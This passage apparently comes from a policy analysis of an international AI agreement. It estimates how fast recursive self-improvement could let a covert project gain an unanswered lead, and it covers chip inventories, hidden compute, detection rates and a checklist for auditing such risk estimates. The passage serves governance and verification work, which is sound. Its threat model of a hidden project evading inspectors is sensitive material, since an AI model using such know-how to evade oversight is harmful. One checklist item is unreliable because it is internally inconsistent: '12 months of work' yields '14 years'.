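To estimate how much work remains, the most useful thing to measure is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Its rough estimate of the gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and the effect has been growing. If the gain reaches 15%, the remaining work could shrink quickly, so an agreement would need to start before then.

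An initial chip inventory would narrow the range of estimates for hidden compute and help inspectors find missing chips. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. If a hidden stock were equally uncertain, the time to lead would vary by a factor of 2.3, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. An accurate inventory would be even more useful if inspectors controlled all new chips, because one search at the start would then be enough, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

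The detection rate is harder to measure because nobody has searched for a real covert AI project. Governments could test themselves by hiding a data centre of known size and timing how long analysts take to find it. They could also rehearse the decision that follows detection, which accounted for most of the delay over Syria's al-Kibar reactor and Russia's 9M729 missile.

### Checking someone else's estimate

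1. Check that the estimate states its end point. People who worked on Plan A have put the risk from a covert project at about 10% and at about 20%, but these are chances of different events. The first is that a project reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040, while the second includes a project that is merely on course to overtake the agreement and forces the others to react.

2. See whether it separates research compute from training compute. Some models leave experiments out altogether: in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compute only runs AI researchers, a simplification the paper acknowledges as critical.

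3. Look for gains counted twice. A forecast that 12 months of work remain already includes the help researchers get from AI. Dividing the resulting 14 years by a further 1.7 for that help would wrongly give about eight.

4. Ask whether it treats an average detection time as a guarantee. If the detection rate is constant, 37% of projects are still hidden when the average latency has passed.

5. Check that linked inputs change together. A larger stock should raise the detection rate as well as the project's speed. If inspectors control new chips, the project should also lose its supply of replacements.

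6. Move the starting date. In the base case here, signing nine months later would raise the chance of an unanswered lead from 7% to 54%, and signing a year earlier would reduce it to 0.4%.
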